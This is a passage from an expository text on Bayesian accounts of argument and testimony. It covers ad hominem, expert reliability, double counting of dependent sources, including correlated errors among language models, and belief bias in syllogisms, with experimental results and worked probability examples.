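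In the mechanic's case, "he gets commission on brakes" is a circumstantial attack and a good argument. If it lowers the customer's probability that he is honest from 1 to 0.7, the likelihood ratio for his verdict falls from 9 to 2.5. Pollock would call the attack an undercutter, because at most it returns the customer to the probability she held before the mechanic spoke. Someone who concludes "he's a crook, so my brakes must be fine" has therefore overreacted to a relevant fact. If the mechanic shows her the worn brake pads and she can judge them herself, his commission no longer matters.

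A doctor who smokes while telling patients to stop can be accused of hypocrisy, a *tu quoque*, but his smoking is no evidence that his warning is wrong. If anything, the warning is slightly more credible because he has a motive to think smoking harmless. In experiments by van Eemeren and colleagues, people found the *tu quoque* the least unreasonable of the three kinds of personal attack and the abusive kind the most unreasonable. But they were rating moves in a discussion, and a charge of inconsistency can be a fair demand for an explanation even when it is poor evidence about the claim.

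Van Eemeren and his co-workers also suspected that abuse so often goes unnoticed outside the laboratory because it looks like legitimate criticism of an authority. In one of their dialogues, a museum curator says that a renovated building is in excellent shape and perfectly safe, and a journalist replies that a curator may know about art but not about the safety of buildings. Participants judged replies like this to be neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Pragma-dialecticians count the reply as a fallacy, because the curator never claimed to be right on account of being a curator.

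On the Bayesian account, the participants' uncertainty looks sensible. The curator gave no evidence beyond the assertion, so a listener who believes it is relying on the curator's word, whether or not the curator asked for that. The curator's field of expertise then matters a good deal. But the curator may have been passing on an engineer's report, and the journalist would have done better to ask whether that was so.

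Bayesians have also analysed a cruder, related argument, that an idea is bad because Hitler favoured it. *Because Hitler did it! Quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) treats Hitler's approval as evidence with a likelihood ratio. If a listener thinks that Hitler would have favoured 60% of bad policies and 30% of good ones, his support for a policy doubles the odds that it is bad. His fondness for dogs has a ratio near 1, because many good people like dogs too.

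Their paper describes three experiments. In the first two, the researchers asked participants for the relevant probabilities and used Bayes' theorem to calculate how convincing each of them should find the argument. In the third, they gave participants the frequencies. Participants' ratings matched the calculated values well in all three, with no adjustable parameters. The third is the most informative because participants couldn't choose probabilities to justify a rating they already had in mind.

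Evidence about a speaker's character can be relevant even when listeners have been told to ignore it. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, discuss jurors who hear that a witness has a bad past and then learn that the rules of evidence forbid them to consider it. A history of lying is relevant to whether the witness is lying now. Courts can still have good reasons to exclude it, for instance if jurors tend to give it more weight than it deserves, and such a rule is consistent with Bayes' theorem.

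### When the claim changes trust in the speaker

In the Bovens–Hartmann model, an unlikely claim reduces trust in the person who makes it, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people reason this way in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In one example, some participants read a claim by a speaker named Michael that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read his claim that the best remedy is plenty to drink. Michael was described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

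One group rated the claim from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made it. Another group rated Michael's reliability before and after hearing what he said. Collins and colleagues ran both versions twice, first with volunteers recruited mostly through a Swedish university (99 and 131 people) and then with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks (79 each). The table shows the average changes.

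| Change in rating | University volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Three of the four effects appeared in both samples. The fourth, a fall in trust after an unexpected claim, was clear among the university volunteers, but the Mechanical Turk data were too uncertain to show whether it occurred there. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch provide separate support for the model, since their participants at first trusted a source less after it made an unlikely claim.

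In a third experiment, Collins and colleagues never mentioned reliability. They told each of 416 people that Michael had said something expected, that he had said something unexpected, or neither. Everyone then rated a new, neutral claim of his, such as that a medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks. People rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher after an expected remark than after an unexpected one. So they had formed a view of Michael from his first remark and applied it to his second without being asked.

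Nearly all of that gap came from the unexpected remark. An expected remark raised ratings by only 0.09 compared with no remark, which could easily be chance. The formula contains a similar asymmetry, so this pattern may not reflect a bias towards distrust. If an unreliable source asserts a claim half the time, the ratio h/a can fall almost to 0 for an absurd claim but can't exceed 2 for an obvious one. An obvious claim, such as that people with coughs should drink plenty, therefore earns a source little trust.

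The second row of the table is harder for Bovens and Hartmann's model to explain. In their model, the worst possible source answers by tossing a coin, so its reports leave belief unchanged, but participants believed claims less after hearing them from an unreliable source. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for this. It assigns probabilities to how often the listener thinks the source is right, which can range from never to always. A source that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so hearing it make a claim is evidence against the claim. Collins and colleagues call such sources anti-reliable, and give the example of a car dealer who says that one vehicle is better than another.

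Their results fit this second model better, but it isn't obvious that the participants were right. A source that is wrong more often than chance must have a motive to mislead or make some systematic error, and ignorance supplies neither. If someone who knows nothing about coughs says that a remedy cures them, that isn't evidence that it doesn't. The results may also have an explanation that doesn't require anti-reliability. Participants who read the claim on its own may have imagined an ordinary source, then lowered their rating on learning that the only person vouching for it was an addict. That would be an argument from ignorance, like the one behind faint praise.

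### Whether experts are right often enough

So far, the listener has supplied a number for the expert's reliability. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi questions the assumption that this number is high. He argues that an expert's judgment is evidence only if expert judgments are reliable, and that studies show experts often do little better than novices or chance. He doesn't think adding premises or critical questions to the scheme helps, since every version still relies on the assumption that an expert's word is a reason for belief. Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, defends the same conclusion against another critic, David Botting.

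In arguing that expert judgment isn't evidence, Mizrahi asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. But such a watch would give strong evidence of the time. A twelve-hour watch can show 720 different times. If its errors are spread evenly, a reading of 3:17 is about 880 times as likely when the time is 3:17 as at any other given minute. A person with no other idea of the time should give 3:17 a probability of 0.55, and each other minute less than 0.001. Similarly, a doctor who picks the right disease out of fifty 55% of the time tells the patient a great deal. On a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, an expert who is right 55% of the time is only about 1.2 times as likely to give an answer when it is true as when it is false. Mizrahi is right that the expert's word is weak evidence in that case, but it is not worthless.

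Reports of how often experts are wrong need the same care, because one can infer little about the strength of expert evidence from an error rate without a prior. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, cites David Freedman's conclusion that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals were mistaken. This implies a posterior probability of about one in three that a published finding is true. Suppose that only one in twenty of the ideas researchers test is true. Publication has then raised the odds from 1:19 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. In that case, a reader should doubt any single finding but still treat its publication as strong evidence for it.

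Mizrahi's other line of evidence concerns bias. He lists studies in which judges were swayed by irrelevant starting figures, doctors by whether a treatment was described in terms of gains or losses, and moral philosophers by the order of the examples. To avoid picking only studies that suited him, he searched a database for work comparing experts with novices and examined 17 results, which were mixed. Fingerprint examiners resisted misleading suggestions better than novices did, and in one study clinicians showed less confirmation bias than students. One bias was particular to experts, who find it hard to set aside what they know when predicting what others know.

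These results show that experts make some of the same mistakes as everyone else, but not how far their judgments depend on the truth. Biased judgments can still be informative, just as bathroom scales that read two kilos too heavy still distinguish a child from an adult. Comparing experts with novices helps show whether expertise gives an opinion more weight. If the two groups were equally accurate, an expert's opinion could still be evidence, but no stronger than a novice's.

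Walton replies to Mizrahi that a layperson should question an expert critically rather than simply decide whether to trust her. This advice is useful to a patient who can ask her doctor for reasons, but it is harder to follow when the reasons are as technical as the verdict. Walton himself notes that people defer to experts too readily and that a clever speaker can make a questioner look presumptuous.

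*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) criticizes earlier theories of the argument from expert opinion for neglecting research on how experts perform. It proposes rebuilding Walton's critical questions from studies of the conditions that make experts accurate, then putting them into a Bayesian network. A listener would ask not only whether someone is an expert, but also whether the subject is one in which experts do well. Astronomers can predict a comet's return decades ahead because its orbit is regular, whereas a political analyst predicting next year's election has much less regularity to rely on.

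This seems the right way to take Mizrahi's objection, since it replaces a general doubt about experts with a number that can be high for astronomers and near 1 for pundits. It helps more with judging expertise than trustworthiness, because a listener can't learn from a field's track record whether a particular expert has been paid to say what he says. A listener who can't judge the experts' answers may also be unable to judge the research on experts, and would then have to trust whoever summarises it for her.

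### Trusting those who agree with us

People who don't know a source's track record may instead trust sources whose claims seem plausible given what they already believe. Collins and colleagues stress that this applies widely, because people seldom catch a source in a proven error but hear claims that strike them as unlikely every day.

Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.9 to a claim that is false. Two strangers discuss it in front of her. She gives each a 0.6 probability of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable person is equally likely to assert or deny the claim. The first stranger, who is reliable, denies the claim, and the second, who is unreliable, asserts it. Their reports cancel out, so she remains at 0.9, but her trust in the reliable stranger falls to 0.075 and her trust in the unreliable one rises to 0.675.

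The strangers then disagree about something on which she has no opinion. She should now give the unreliable stranger's answer a probability of 0.8. Her mistake about the first question has led her into a probable mistake about an unrelated one, even though she has followed Bayes' theorem at every step. She was misled by her own prior but did not reason badly. She would reason badly if she now counted the second stranger's original assertion again, as the physicist would if she counted the same tracks twice.

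Two listeners who disagree can also move apart in this way. Suppose one starts at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and a source to whom both initially assign a reliability of 0.6 asserts the claim. Under the Bovens–Hartmann model, their trust in the source diverges, to 0.71 and 0.38, but both become more confident in the claim, reaching 0.94 and 0.5. If the second listener instead thinks the source is right only 30% of the time, the same assertion lowers her belief from 0.2 to 0.1. Collins and colleagues report that simulated groups following Olsson and Angere's model typically split into opposed camps, and they suggest something similar contributes to political polarisation. Their experiments show the tendency in individuals, but not its effect on a society, where people also choose whom to listen to.

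A rule against judging sources by what they say wouldn't help, because people use the same inference to recognise cranks. Someone's claim that the earth is flat is good evidence that he is a poor guide to astronomy. How good the inference is depends on how good the prior belief about the claim is.

The woman with the two strangers can correct her mistake if they also make claims she can check. If one of the second stranger's claims turns out to be false, he can't be a reliable source in the model's strict sense. Her belief in the original claim then falls from 0.9 to 0.69, because only the honest stranger's denial still counts. If the honest stranger then gets two checkable things right, it falls further, to 0.41. Her belief changes because she has learned which stranger to believe, not because she has any direct evidence about the original claim. The method depends on the strangers being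 as reliable about the things she can check as about the things she can't, and a source who wanted to mislead her would have good reason to get the checkable things right.

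## Whether people notice that several reports share one source

Textbooks list "everyone says so", an appeal to popular opinion, as a fallacy because majorities can be wrong. Bayesian analyses by Korb and by Hahn and Oaksford instead treat the agreement of many people as testimony from many sources, which can be strong evidence, but only if the sources are independent. The six neighbours who could outweigh an honest mechanic each formed an opinion separately. If five of them had just asked the sixth, the six together would carry no more weight than the sixth alone.

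### What three reports are worth

Suppose three people say that a restaurant has closed. Each would say so 80% of the time if it had closed and 20% of the time if it hadn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. A listener initially gives the closure a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. If the reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, and her odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16. Her probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after the first report, 0.8 after the second and 0.94 after the third.

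If the second and third speakers only repeat the first, they would say the same thing whether or not the restaurant had closed. Their reports then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener's probability should stay at 0.5. A listener who goes on to 0.94 has counted one report three times. This is double counting, the same mistake the physicist made when she reused her tracks.

The speakers' reports can be related even though they are conditionally independent. Before anyone speaks, the probability that the second person will say "closed" is 0.32. After the first person says it, the probability rises to 0.5, because the restaurant is now more likely to have closed. But if we already know whether the restaurant has closed, the probability is 0.8 if it has and 0.2 if it hasn't, whatever the first person said.

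Many real cases lie between independence and pure repetition. Suppose each later speaker has a probability c of copying the first and otherwise judges for herself. The likelihood ratio of each later report is then

[ c + 0.8(1 − c) ] / [ c + 0.2(1 − c) ]

| Chance that each later speaker copied | Ratio of each later report | Ratio of all three reports | Posterior from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 64 | 0.94 |
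| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |

The listener needs to know only roughly how likely copying was, not who copied whom. In 2020, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch examined how partial dependence between sources affects people's beliefs and trust in those sources.

Speakers' reports can also be dependent even if the speakers never meet. *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) gives the example of two friends who both say it will rain tomorrow, having heard it on the same news broadcast. A Bayesian network represents this with an arrow from the weather to the broadcast and an arrow from the broadcast to each friend. If the friends had looked at separate forecasts, the network would have two forecasts, each with its own arrow from the weather.

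Suppose the broadcast has a likelihood ratio of 4, and each friend passes on what it said correctly 90% of the time. One friend's report of rain then has a ratio of 2.8, two friends' reports have a combined ratio of 3.8, and three friends' have 3.98. The ratio can't exceed 4 however many friends report rain, because each extra report only helps confirm what the broadcast said, not that the broadcast was right.

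### The illusion of consensus

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people discount agreement that goes back to one source. They ran five online experiments with 240 people each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about the Japanese economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones that each cited a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

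The table shows how much higher each of the first two groups rated the claim than the third group did, in this experiment and the later ones.

| Experiment | Four sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| Articles on Japan, after a question about who the sources were | +14 | +11 |
| Articles on Japan, people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
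| Articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In every experiment except the last, the gap between the two columns was small enough to be due to chance. Participants could pick the experts' names from a list, so they hadn't simply overlooked the sources. In the first experiment, the result held among people who picked all the names correctly.

The result in the fourth row looks the most damaging to the idea that people reason well. Before reading anything, half the participants said that articles citing separate sources would be more believable than articles all citing the same one. A third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the single source. Those who preferred separate sources still became much more confident after reading articles that repeated one source. But this comparison had only about 40 people in each group, and people might well have partly discounted the repeated source,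 producing a real six-point gap that so small a sample couldn't confirm. When Yousif and colleagues dropped the most extreme ratings from the third experiment, confidence was reliably lower after a repeated source than after four separate ones, though still above the baseline.

In the bear experiment, students at the school claimed that a bear was or wasn't on the campus. Participants gave almost no extra weight to repeated reports from the same source, so they can't have been just counting articles.

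### Why a repeated source might deserve more weight

A Bayesian can defend the participants in two ways. First, nobody told them that the four experts had worked independently, and four economists may well have drawn on the same official figures, which would make the "true" consensus partly false. Second, a source that four journalists chose may be a better one. Yousif and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and add that even students may have picked the source they found most persuasive.

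Suppose a reader thinks an economist is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or useless (right half the time), and that a journalist is twice as likely to cite a good one. After one article, the reader should be 67% sure that the economist is good. The economist's forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which would raise the reader's confidence in it from 50% to 70%. If four journalists independently chose the same economist, the reader should be 94% sure that the economist is good. The likelihood ratio would then be 3.6, which would raise confidence in the forecast from 50% to 78%. If the four articles instead cited different economists who had independently made the same forecast, confidence would rise from 50% to 97%.

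So repeated citation justifies some extra confidence, but much less than independent agreement does. The defence needs both of its assumptions to explain why the two groups gave nearly equal ratings. It does predict a different result for the bear, because several students who each saw a bear are plainly separate witnesses, while one student doesn't become a better witness when four papers quote her.

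Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested the first assumption in 2022 by making the sources' independence clearer. In one study, participants read tweets about election polls and judged which candidate would win. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), people found a true consensus more convincing than a false one when they understood that the pollsters had gathered their evidence independently. So the effect disappeared, or at least shrank, once participants had the information that, according to the defence, they had lacked.

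The second assumption also has some support. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that participants in earlier studies often described a frequently cited expert as especially credible. People may invent such reasons after giving a rating, so this is weaker evidence than the polls. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Alister and colleagues in which the average preference for independent experts was small because only 23% of participants consistently showed it.

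Connor Desai and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had shown people too few reports for the difference to emerge. Their participants first read two mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, one for and one against. They then read nine more posts in favour, in three batches, and rated their agreement after each batch. For one group every post cited a new expert, while for the other the posts cited the same expert through different news outlets.

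After the first batch, confidence had risen by a similar amount in both groups. It then kept rising for the group with new experts and levelled off for the group with a single expert. The analysis covered 132 people, and a second experiment with 146 people gave similar results when the posts opposed the crops. The network predicts the levelling off, since a single source can raise confidence only so far. The similar start is harder to reconcile with the network, because four independent experts should already have raised confidence more than one expert. Perhaps people need several repetitions to notice that the source is the same. Both experiments used the same topic, chosen because most people have no strong opinion about it.

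### When people know who saw what

Whalen and colleagues told participants exactly what each speaker had seen, so they didn't have to guess. An experimenter fills a bag from one of two urns. Five-sixths of the balls in the red urn are red and the rest are blue, and the proportions are reversed in the blue urn. Three of her friends look at balls from the bag, and all say the bag was filled from the red urn. The participant then sees a blue ball. Each ball favours the urn of its own colour by a likelihood ratio of 5.

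- In the first version, the friends sit in separate rooms with a ball each. Three red balls against one blue leave a ratio of 5³/5 = 25 for the red urn, or a probability of 0.96.
- In the second, they sit together with a ball each and speak in turn. The first two name the colour of their own ball. The third would say "red" whatever she held, since two red balls outweigh one blue, so she adds nothing. The ratio is 5²/5 = 5, and the probability is 0.83.
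- In the third, all three look at the same ball. One red ball against one blue leaves the probability at 0.5.

These figures assume that each friend names the likelier urn, or the urn her own ball favors if the evidence is balanced. The second version is a small information cascade, in which people who hear earlier opinions stop revealing their own evidence.

The 123 participants rated the two urns on an eleven-point scale. They trusted the three friends less when all had seen the same ball than when the friends sat in separate rooms (by 0.8 standard deviations) or spoke in turn (by 0.55). The model predicts a smaller gap between separate rooms and speaking in turn, and participants did not reliably distinguish the two.

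A second experiment, with 401 people, included versions in which participants heard only the last of the three friends. Participants trusted three friends who had seen the same ball more than they trusted one friend who had seen it, by about half a standard deviation. That would be pure double counting if the friends always reported honestly and correctly. If they sometimes misreport, the extra friends help establish what colour the ball was, like the second friend who heard the broadcast. A version of the model that allows for these errors fitted the ratings better in all three experiments.

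### When a dependent speaker tells more

Dependence makes agreement less informative, but it can make dissent more informative. Whalen and colleagues' third experiment, with 124 people, used two jars. Nine-tenths of the coloured balls were red in one jar and blue in the other. One jar also held a single white ball, and the other a single black ball. Two friends now named one jar, and the third named the other.

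If the friends sat apart, the third had probably drawn a ball of the less common colour, and the majority is right with a probability of about 0.90. If she had heard the other two, she would contradict them only if she held the ball that proved them wrong, so the listener should side with her. Participants moved in this direction, trusting the majority 0.65 standard deviations less when the friends had heard one another than when they hadn't.

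Pilditch and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that dependent reports can sometimes be more informative than independent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior doctor nearly always agrees with her consultant. When the consultant says a rash is harmless, the junior disagrees 2% of the time if it is harmless and 30% of the time if it isn't. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 in favour of "harmless", but her disagreement has a ratio of 0.30/0.02 = 15 against it. If the consultant's opinion has a ratio of 4 in favour, a patient who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the rash is harmless should lower it to 0.21 after hearing the junior disagree with the consultant. If the junior were independent and as reliable as the consultant, her disagreement would only cancel the consultant's opinion and return the patient to 0.5.

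### Correlation neglect when accuracy pays

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested people at the University of Bonn on a task with no hidden assumptions. Participants were paid for accurately estimating how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each generated an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others. This is like reading three newspapers that each add a reporter's findings to the same agency story.

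In one round the four computers gave 12, 9, 10 and 0. The second group saw 12, then the average of 12 with each of the other numbers (10.5, 11 and 6). They could recover the originals by doubling each average and subtracting 12, so both groups had the same information, and the best estimate for both was 7.75. Averaging the four messages the second group saw gives 9.88, because computer A's number receives five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

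The groups differed in the predicted direction in nine rounds out of ten. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect from 0 (full correction) to 1 (simply averaging the messages). The second group's median score was 0.68, and it was 0.65 in a version that paid three times as much. Most people scored near 0 or 1, so the typical participant either understood the problem or missed it. In the basic version, neglect cost participants nearly half of what they could expect to earn for accuracy.

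The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. According to the online appendix to Enke and Zimmermann, the median was only 0.24 when 46 other people did the same task with unlimited time to read the instructions, and 0 in a simpler version with two computers and one average. Most people also answered correctly when they met both kinds of problem in one session, which drew their attention to the difference. So they could do the arithmetic, but many didn't see that it was needed.

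Neither part of the Bayesian defence applies here. The instructions explained how the computers produced the numbers, participants had to pass a test on this before starting, and nobody had selected computer A for being better, so double counting was simply a mistake. The defence accounts well for the bear and the polls, and at least partly for the newspaper articles, where readers had to guess how the sources were related. It also fits the urns, where the relation was explicit and simple. When the relation is complicated, people double count even if it is explicit and mistakes cost them money. Real news is usually complicated and unclear about its sources, so a reader may have a good excuse for an overconfident belief and still have double counted.

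Reasonable people's beliefs can also diverge when they disagree about whether sources are independent. Suppose three reports favour a policy and three oppose it, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 in its own direction. A listener who thinks that the supporters judged independently and the opponents copied one another will go from 0.5 to 0.94. A listener who thinks the reverse will fall to 0.06. *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) presents computer models and experiments in support of this Bayesian explanation, which doesn't require either side to reason in a biased way.

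### Agreement among language models

A person who gets the same answer from three AI systems also has to judge whether those answers are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

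Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this may come from the questions, because if an answer key is wrong, two good models that both find the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake.

How often two models fail on the same questions matters, and so does how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. Kim and colleagues' 60% measures only the second. The table is for two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Both fail on 15% of the questions, which is an invented figure.

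| How the models fail | Both right | Same wrong answer | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with random wrong answers | 0.64 | 0.013 | 0.98 |
| Independently, with the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 0.64 | 0.024 | 0.96 |
| Together on 15% of questions, with the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

In the last row, agreement is still evidence, since it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.89. But a user who assumed independence would expect one agreed answer in fifty to be wrong, when about one in nine is.

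*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of each pair of models, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. The three models, with a mean correlation of 0.77, are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

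Shared errors also limit the benefit of letting models vote. If 15 independent voters were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that model's answer.

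## Whether people judge the argument or its conclusion

Many psychologists suspect that people often approve of an argument because they already believe its conclusion. They call this tendency belief bias.

Two arguments from a classic experiment, slightly reworded here, show the problem. Both start from the premises that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap.

- "So some cigarettes are not addictive." This is valid. If nothing addictive is cheap, the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. But hardly anyone believes the conclusion.
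- "So some addictive things are not cigarettes." This is invalid. The premises would still be true in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. But everyone knows that the conclusion is true.

People who judge the argument should accept the one about cigarettes and reject the one about addictive things, while those who judge the conclusion will do the opposite.

### Four kinds of syllogism

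In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates arguments like these in short passages written as news articles. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Each student judged one argument of each kind. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, repeated the test with changes. The table shows the percentage of arguments the students accepted.

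| Argument | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Both the validity of an argument and the believability of its conclusion affected whether students accepted it. In the first experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 46 points when the argument was valid and by 84 points when it was invalid. Believability also had a larger effect on invalid arguments in the other two experiments, though in the third the difference was just short of statistical significance.

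The students might have missed the premises among the other sentences, so in the second experiment one group saw the premises alone. In the third, students received stronger instructions to say "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Belief bias persisted in both experiments.

Some students thought aloud as they worked. On about a quarter of the problems they reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, and belief influenced them least on these. When the argument was valid but unbelievable, 70% of the students who reasoned this way correctly accepted it, compared with 30% of those who mentioned only the conclusion. The same student could accept one valid but unbelievable argument and reject another. In the third experiment, 16 students accepted one such argument and 16 rejected it. Nine of those who accepted it also accepted a second, as did eight of those who rejected it.

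Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for why belief matters more when the argument is invalid. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call them selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity. Under selective scrutiny, people accept a conclusion they believe and check the logic only when they don't believe it. Under misinterpreted necessity, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, they rely on what they believe.

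The thinking-aloud records provided little evidence of selective scrutiny. Students went back to the premises slightly more often when they disbelieved the conclusion, but the difference was far too small to explain the acceptance rates. Evans and his co-authors also suggested a simpler explanation, that believable conclusions may have encouraged acceptance more than unbelievable ones encouraged rejection. Other students had rated the "believable" conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the "unbelievable" ones only about a point below the middle.

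### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold

In the first experiment, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but equally often when it was believable. For almost thirty years, most researchers took results like this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit objected that subtracting acceptance rates is a poor way to measure reasoning.

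They used signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as spotting faint lights. In this theory, each argument produces some feeling of strength. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones. A person says "valid" when the feeling exceeds a threshold. Her ability to reason is the difference between the average strength she feels for valid arguments and for invalid ones, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold is separate, since she can be good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones and still be too ready to say "valid".

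Suppose the distance is 1, and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 1.5 standard deviations lower | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

The difference shrinks by more than half even though the person reasons just as well as before. She has become so willing to say "valid" that her acceptance rate for valid arguments can rise only a little further.

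To see whether real answers follow this pattern, Dube and his colleagues asked people how confident they were in each judgment. The six-point scale, from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid", gave the researchers several thresholds for counting an argument as accepted. For each threshold, they plotted the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones. The subtraction method predicts that the points for one level of ability will lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve, as signal detection theory predicts. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. Dube and his colleagues concluded that belief changes how readily people say "valid" but doesn't affect their reasoning.

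Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that the line is straight when people only answer "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most earlier studies. They defended a model in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. Suppose she detects it 40% of the time, for valid and invalid arguments alike, and otherwise guesses "valid" half the time. She then accepts 70% of valid arguments and 30% of invalid ones. If a believable conclusion makes her guess "valid" nine times in ten, she accepts 94% and 54%, which is still a difference of 40 points. In this model, guessing "valid" more often doesn't change the difference, so a smaller difference must mean that she detects validity or invalidity less often. Klauer and Kellen reported that their model fitted the older data significantly better and Dube's data somewhat better. They concluded that belief bias involves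 more than a greater tendency to answer "valid".

The two models can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same percentages. Kellen and Dube later worked together on a larger analysis, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 22 studies with confidence ratings and 993 participants. The distance between valid and invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates. On average, then, belief did not affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones.

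The 1983 results fit this less neatly. Calculated from the percentages in the second and third experiments, the distances are 0.7 and 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.4 and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. But these figures come from small groups, and Trippas and his co-authors warn that pooling the answers of people with different abilities and thresholds can distort such estimates.

Effects in different groups can also cancel out in an average. In one of the 22 studies, 182 people had taken a test of three trick questions. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. Many people say 5 days, but the answer is 100. The 111 people who got at least one question right told valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable (a distance of 1.38) than when it was believable (0.91). For the 71 who got none right, the distances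 were 0.49 and 0.55. So selective scrutiny may describe more reflective people, who look harder at an argument when they doubt its conclusion. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reviews a related finding from 2013. When people of high ability judged complex syllogisms with unlimited time, belief affected their accuracy as well as their willingness to say "valid".

Even where ability stays the same, a believable conclusion might make every argument for it feel stronger, valid or not, instead of lowering the threshold. In the model, raising the felt strength of all these arguments by one unit gives exactly the same answers as lowering the threshold by one unit. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by showing some people only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. They argued that belief bias should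 persist in this design if it comes from the threshold, but not if it comes from felt strength. The bias was as large as when each person saw both kinds, which favours the threshold explanation.

### When belief is a fair guide to validity

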